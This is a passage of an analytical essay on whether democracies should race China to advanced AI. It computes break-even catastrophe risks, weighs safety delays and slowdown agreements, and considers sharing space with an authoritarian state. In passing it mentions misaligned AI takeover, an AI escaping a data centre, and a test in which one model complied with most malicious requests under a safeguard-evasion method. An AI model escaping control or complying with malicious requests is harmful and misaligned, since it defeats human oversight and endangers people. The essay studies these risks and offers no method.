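If regimes kept changing at these rates for centuries, who won the race would hardly matter in the long run. So L can be large only if something makes the winner's regime permanent fairly soon. AI could do that, but it could also raise the risk to a democracy far above the 0.5% in the years immediately after victory.

This correction applies only to estimates of L that assume each country's present institutions will last forever. The Monte Carlo simulation that gave 16% and Forethought's figures for extreme power concentration already allow for American decision-makers taking power for themselves, so correcting them would count the same danger twice.

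The formula also gives all lasting autocracies the same value, but a small group that overthrew a democracy might rule worse than an established party, particularly if seizing power favours ruthless people. Suppose that such a group's rule is worth 0.1, a party's is worth 0.3, and s is 10%. With q at 60%, L is 42%. With q at 20%, V_D is 0.28 and V_A is 0.37, so L is −32% and an authoritarian victory has the higher expected value. But a party is vulnerable to AI-enabled coups too. If such a group ended up ruling half of the lasting autocracies that followed a party's victory, V_A would fall to 0.28 and, with q still at 20%, L would be zero.

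## How much extra catastrophe risk would an estimate justify?

Someone with an estimate of L can work out how much extra catastrophe risk is worth accepting to stop an authoritarian state from winning. A 2013 model of AI races includes a quantity much like L, called *enmity*, and shows how it affects safety.

### Enmity and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

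A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. For a democracy that judges the future impartially and races against an authoritarian state, e equals L. The model excludes values of e above 1, where a team would prefer disaster to its rival's success.

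Capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and µ, so a large µ means that skill usually decides the race and skipping precautions gains little. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each such win is worth se more than a rival's. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in cases where the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n if there are n teams. Gain and loss balance when

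s = µ / (en)

or at full safety, if that number is above 1. With two teams and µ at 1, both take every precaution as long as e is 0.5 or less. At an e of 0.75 the risk of disaster is 33%, and at 1 it is 50%.

Neither team gains from this extra danger, because both cut precautions by the same amount and each still wins half the time. A government that races to improve its odds is therefore betting that its rival will cut precautions by less.

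The result changes if every team knows the others' capabilities. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake only by accepting a safety level just below s − Δ. It prefers to lose as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, so the leader can choose any safety level up to Δ/e without the second team trying to overtake. With a lead of 0.2, the leader can choose full safety if e is 0.2, but only 40% if e is 0.5 and 20% if e is 1.

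Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team has the same enmity, but the e in that calculation is the second-place team's enmity. By the same reasoning, an American leader's room for caution would depend on how much the Chinese government dreads an American victory. American talk of total dominance could increase that dread and leave the leader less room for caution.

In the model, less enmity always means less risk, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals build trust, share discoveries or merge their projects. They were surprised to find that knowing teams' capabilities can increase the risk. With two teams and both e and µ at 1, the risk of disaster is 50% if neither team knows any capability, including its own, and 67% if both teams know both capabilities.

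### The break-even risk

The model predicts what competing teams would do, but someone deciding whether to race needs to know the *break-even risk*, the extra probability of catastrophe at which racing and not racing have equal expected value.

Let p be the chance that a democracy wins and c the chance of a catastrophe that leaves nothing of value, whether through a misaligned AI takeover or a war. V_A equals (1 − L)V_D, so the expected value of the future is

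V_D × (1 − c)(1 − (1 − p)L)

Suppose racing raises p from p₀ to p₁, and the risk of catastrophe without racing is c₀. Racing breaks even when it adds

(1 − c₀)(p₁ − p₀)L / (1 − (1 − p₁)L)

to that risk, whatever the size of V_D. The table sets c₀ at 10% and p₀ at 70%. Both are illustrative, as are the three values of p₁.

| L | Points of added risk if p rises to 90% | If p rises to 80% | If p rises to 72% |
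|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 16% | 2.9 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 40% | 7.5 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 9.5 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 17.8 | 9.9 | 2.2 |
| 150% | 31.8 | 19.3 | 4.7 |

The 16% and 40% rows correspond to the estimates derived earlier from the EA Forum simulation and from Forethought's figures on power concentration.

How much racing helps a democracy win matters about as much as L does. If L is 50% and racing raises p by 20 points, racing is worthwhile as long as it adds less than 9.5 points of risk. Halving the gain in p lowers that limit to 5.0 points, and halving L instead lowers it to 4.6. Someone who is certain that an authoritarian victory would be terrible still can't say how much risk racing justifies without some idea of how much racing would help prevent one.

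*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. With the table's inputs, if racing raised p by 20 points, that gain could justify an extra 10 points of risk only if L were above 53%. If racing raised p by 10 points, L would have to be above 91%.

The limit also depends on the risk that exists anyway. If c₀ were 50% instead of 10%, the limit would fall from 9.5 points to 5.3, because there would be less chance of enjoying a democratic victory. If L is above about 333%, the future without racing has a negative expected value, so the formula justifies any risk, even certain extinction. Few people would accept that conclusion, but anyone who thinks an authoritarian victory would probably lead to vast suffering has to explain why they reject it.

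A takeover might also leave something of value. If it preserved 20% of V_D, the justified extra risk would rise from 9.5 points to 12, because a takeover would destroy less value. This adjustment does not apply to extinction.

### When one side would be more careful

The formula uses the same c whoever wins, but many people think a democratic developer would be safer. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) used such a belief to explain why Anthropic slows down but will not stop on its own. The commenter argued that stopping alone is a bad bet if things have an 80% chance of going right when Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly and a 60% chance when anyone else does.

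That argument is not about the value of an authoritarian future. Suppose the same two figures applied whichever side won, and racing raised p from 70% to 90%. Racing would then break even if it reduced everyone's chance of survival by 5% at an L of 0, or by 13% at an L of 50%. Support for racing is therefore poor evidence that L is high.

### What racing may fail to buy

In *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, written for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz separates four claims behind the case for an American race to advanced AI: (1) AI could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage, (2) the United States could build such AI soon enough to make racing worthwhile, (3) American dominance would be good, and (4) racing would remain America's best bet even after its rivals reacted. People usually argue only about the fourth claim and assume the rest. L bears only on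 the third.

Mateusz doubts that a large lead would be enough. The United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get what it wanted. It also did not attack Moscow in the 1950s to keep its nuclear lead. Mateusz argues that if the United States would be equally unwilling to attack China, an advantage that had to be used by force would be pointless. His argument is less convincing for a superintelligence that could disarm a rival with few deaths, but nobody knows whether that is possible.

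The break-even formula assumes that somebody wins outright. If there is only a 30% chance of that, and who leads otherwise makes no difference to the long-run future, the limit on extra catastrophe risk at an L of 50% falls from 9.5 points to 2.7. The limit falls because racing adds danger even when nobody wins outright and it brings no benefit.

An American crash programme might also persuade the Chinese Communist Party to start one of its own. Mateusz found that, as of early 2025, the Party treated AI as one priority among many and seemed mainly interested in particular applications. If it did start a crash programme, both countries would take more risks, as in the model with two equal teams, and p might not change.

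Finally, racing could make a democratic victory less valuable. Mateusz worries that it would concentrate power in a small group of officials and developers, and so damage the democracy it was meant to protect. If racing lowered V_D by 10%, for example because emergency powers stayed in place after the emergency, the limit would drop from 9.5 points to 1.0. Even a small effect can cancel most of the case for racing, because V_D counts in nine out of ten of the futures that racing is supposed to produce.

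### How long a lead?

Few decisions are a choice between an American victory and a Chinese one. A LessWrong commenter suggested that a more realistic choice is whether China builds AGI three to six months after the United States or six to twelve months after. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities America is supposed to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination.

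A longer lead can reduce danger as well as raise p. Aschenbrenner, in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, wants the United States to have a long enough lead to use some of that time to make AI safe. Anthropic makes a similar case in its paper on 2028. It thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening controls on chip exports and stopping Chinese laboratories from copying American models. It warns that a close race would push companies to release models without proper safety work and make governments reluctant to regulate.

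If Anthropic is right, slowing China down both raises p and lowers c. Such a policy would be worthwhile at any L above zero, because it would involve no trade-off between the two risks. The break-even formula is needed only for policies that extend the lead by making American development faster or less careful. People who argue for "winning the race" often support both kinds of policy, but only the second kind requires a high estimate of L.

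Even a lead gained by slowing China could go wrong in two ways. American companies compete with one another, so any company that used the national lead to work on safety would fall behind the others. And a Chinese government that felt trapped might take more risks or attack, which is the danger when the second-placed team sees the leader as an enemy. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in holding back foreign competitors, although that does not make its argument wrong.

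Export controls appear to affect America's lead much more than safety rules do. The blogger Scott Alexander compares the two in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He starts with America's roughly ten-to-one advantage in computing power, which he equates to a lead of one or two years. The safety laws then under discussion required companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test for dangerous abilities. He estimates that the testing would cost about $25 million, compared with $25–75 billion to train a very large model. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would raise the total cost of the rules to about 1% of the cost of training. Later demands, such as outside audits, might add another 1%.

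A 2% increase would turn an advantage of 10 to 1 into 9.8 to 1. By Alexander's conversion between computing power and time, that is a delay of roughly three to six days. Selling advanced chips to China could reduce the advantage to about 2 to 1. Suppose safety rules lowered p from 90% to 89.9%. Even at an L of 90%, they would be worth having if they reduced catastrophe risk by more than 0.09 percentage points.

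Alexander adds that safety rules might even help America, because the security that stops an AI from escaping a data centre also keeps spies out. But he accepts that much stricter rules could one day slow American companies substantially, and that the threat from China would then be a relevant objection to them.

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* reaches a similar conclusion about chips. It estimates that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%. It argues that spending a few hundred million dollars on better enforcement of export controls could determine whether a slight American lead in 2027 disappears by 2030 or grows and lasts beyond 2035. The project's researchers would still prefer an agreement to a race, because they worry most about misaligned AI.

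### A six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes stopping AI development, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but argues that companies need to slow down enough to be safe. In November 2026, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft. The delay is a small test of how much speed a leading company would give up. Amodei called it very substantial because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6–12 months.

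Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates for the AI Futures Project that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway.

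Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of these waits. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are this short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

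The break-even formula can show what such delays would have to achieve. It needs a link between the length of a lead and the chance of winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the leader's chance as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is the lead, σ is the amount of technological uncertainty, and e is the mathematical constant rather than enmity. For illustration, let America's lead be nine months, the middle of Amodei's range, and choose σ so that p is 90%. Suppose too that catastrophe risk is 10% without a delay, that the whole American frontier slows down, and that China does not.

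| Delay | Chance a democracy wins (p) | Points of risk reduction needed if L is 10% | If L is 50% | If L is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 days | 89.8% | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 37 days | 87% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 126 days | 77% | 1.2 | 6.8 | More than 10 |
| 1 year | 32% | 5.6 | More than 10 | More than 10 |

For a delay of a few days, L hardly matters. Even for someone who thinks an authoritarian victory would lose 90% of the future's value, better security and alignment would only have to reduce the risk by a fraction of a percentage point to justify the delay. L can determine whether a delay of four months or more is worthwhile. "More than 10" means that a unilateral delay could not be worthwhile even if it removed the entire risk.

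The table probably overstates the downside of delay. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories keep up partly by training on the output of American models, so an American delay would slow them too. If only one American company waits, the others can maintain the country's lead, though the safety benefit is smaller.

Amodei's earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his waiting periods would not add that much time. A year is also longer than the American lead assumed in the table, so p falls to 32%. Whether this is acceptable depends on the catastrophe risk without a delay. If that risk were 40%, a year's wait would have to reduce it to 14% to break even at an L of 50%.

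Lifland thinks researchers need many years, not one or two, to learn how to make superintelligence safe. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and to show China that America is serious. He would then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and was determined to race, he would resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China". He and Amodei both want to avoid a Chinese victory, and they disagree mainly about how long safety work will take, so a better estimate of L would do little to settle their disagreement.

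The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to restrain China. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that even Anthropic's standards fall far short of what safety requires.

### Would China be more willing to slow down?

A LessWrong post from June 2026 argues that China might be more cautious with AI than a democracy would be, because a party obsessed with keeping power has good reason to fear a machine that could take it away. On this view, the more strongly one believes the party is motivated by power, the more one can trust it to prevent an AI takeover. The usual argument for a democratic lead assumes instead that an authoritarian state would be more reckless.

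The post offers some evidence. China turned down Nvidia's H200 chips after the United States allowed their sale, even though Chinese companies were behind and short of computing power. The Chinese government publicised court rulings that protect workers from being replaced by AI, which gives companies less reason to buy it. Private investment in AI in 2025 was about $286 billion in the United States and $12 billion in China, and even the highest estimate of Chinese government funding adds only $56 billion. American polls show widespread distrust of AI, but Congress has not passed a major safety law.

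Most of this has other explanations. China may have refused the chips to protect its own chip industry, and low investment need not mean caution. The post itself mentions Chernobyl, where officials in an authoritarian system hid problems because nobody wanted to report them. A Chinese engineer who noticed a dangerous model could warn the party privately but would risk punishment for warning the public. Anthropic cites a government test in which the Chinese model DeepSeek R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common method of evading safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. That is evidence of weak protection against misuse, but little evidence of whether the party would stop a project it feared losing control of.

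If the post is right, even someone who thinks an authoritarian future would be worse might prefer an authoritarian winner. If T_D and T_A are again the takeover risks under each winner, and a takeover is worth nothing, the two victories are equally good when

L = 1 − (1 − T_D) / (1 − T_A)

If T_D were 20% and T_A 10%, an authoritarian winner would be preferable at any L below 11%. With risks of 40% and 20%, the threshold would be 25%. These risks are invented, but they show that a democratic victory isn't necessarily better overall when L is modest.

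That would not mean anyone should help China win. A Chinese government that feared losing control of AI would also have a reason to accept an agreement under which neither side had to race.

### Agreements to slow down

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends such an agreement, which it calls Plan A. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan slows research, requires more transparency from AI companies, and spreads power across more companies and countries. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. Much of the proposal concerns verification, because neither side trusts the other.

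*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* helps show when a government would want to keep such an agreement. In its model, a government gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival wins, so W plays the same role as enmity. A government that races and wins has an 85% chance of doing so safely. Otherwise it loses control and gets −C. Suppose two governments are evenly matched, and one that breaks the agreement raises its chance of winning from 50% to 80%. If W is 0.5, keeping the agreement is worth 0.75 and breaking it is worth 0.78 − 0.12C, so breaking it is better if C is 0 but worse if C is 1. If W is 1, keeping the agreement is worth only 0.5, and breaking it is better until C reaches 1.5. Governments that dread each other's victory therefore need stronger verification, or a greater fear of losing control, to keep the agreement.

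They also have to agree on who gets what. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A attracts China by offering access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would find hardest to accept. A deal that kept a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment.

### Giving an authoritarian state a share of space

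The concessions might eventually include territory beyond Earth. A short EA Forum post raises the concern that plans like Plan A could let China do as it likes with some fraction of the universe, perhaps in proportion to its population. The author calculates that a dictator could then have power over as many as 10⁵² future people, and finds this deeply wrong even if those people's lives were worth living.

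We can use L to estimate roughly how much value such a deal would lose. If value is linear in resources and an authoritarian state receives a share a of them, the future is worth V_D(1 − aL). As in the hundred-group example, this equals the expected value of a race that the authoritarian state wins with probability a.

Suppose racing would give a democracy a 90% chance of winning and carry a 20% risk of catastrophe. The table shows the largest share the democracy could concede in a deal that reduced that risk to 5% or 15% and still do at least as well as by racing. All the inputs are illustrative.

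| L | Largest share if the deal leaves a 5% risk | Largest share if it leaves a 15% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 68% |
| 50% | 40% | 21% |
| 90% | 26% | 16% |
| 150% | 19% | 13% |

China has about 17% of the world's population. If a deal cut the risk to 5%, a 17% share would be acceptable at every L in the table, including one at which an authoritarian future is worse than extinction. If the deal cut the risk only to 15%, that share would be too large at an L of 90%. So a high L is a reason to bargain hard over the share, but not necessarily to refuse a deal.

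If value has an upper limit, the democratic 83% might already come close to it, so conceding the rest would sacrifice almost no value. But if only goods are limited and suffering is not, the harm done by a cruel ruler with 17% of space could outweigh everything achieved elsewhere. The deal would guarantee that ruler's power, which a race would only make possible. The EA Forum post also considers a more hopeful possibility, that dictators would not use their resources very purposefully, so any harm they did would be tiny compared with the good that others achieved.

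An authoritarian state might also rule differently if it shared the universe than if it controlled all of it. Its people could learn from a neighboring free society and perhaps move there, which might make its future better than V_A. But a rival would also give the regime something to fear, which might make its rule harsher, since OscarD's prediction of milder rule depended on a ruler who felt completely secure.

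A democracy could try to make its consent conditional on a ban on torture and a right to leave. A ruler with no wish to torture anyone would give up little by accepting, but the rulers most likely to refuse are the ones it is most important to restrain. An agreement that either side can enforce would also stop the democracy from intervening if the other side later turned cruel.

The two governments could agree to a slowdown without first settling any of this. They could limit AI training for ten years, forbid anyone from claiming other star systems in that time, and leave the division of space to later negotiations.
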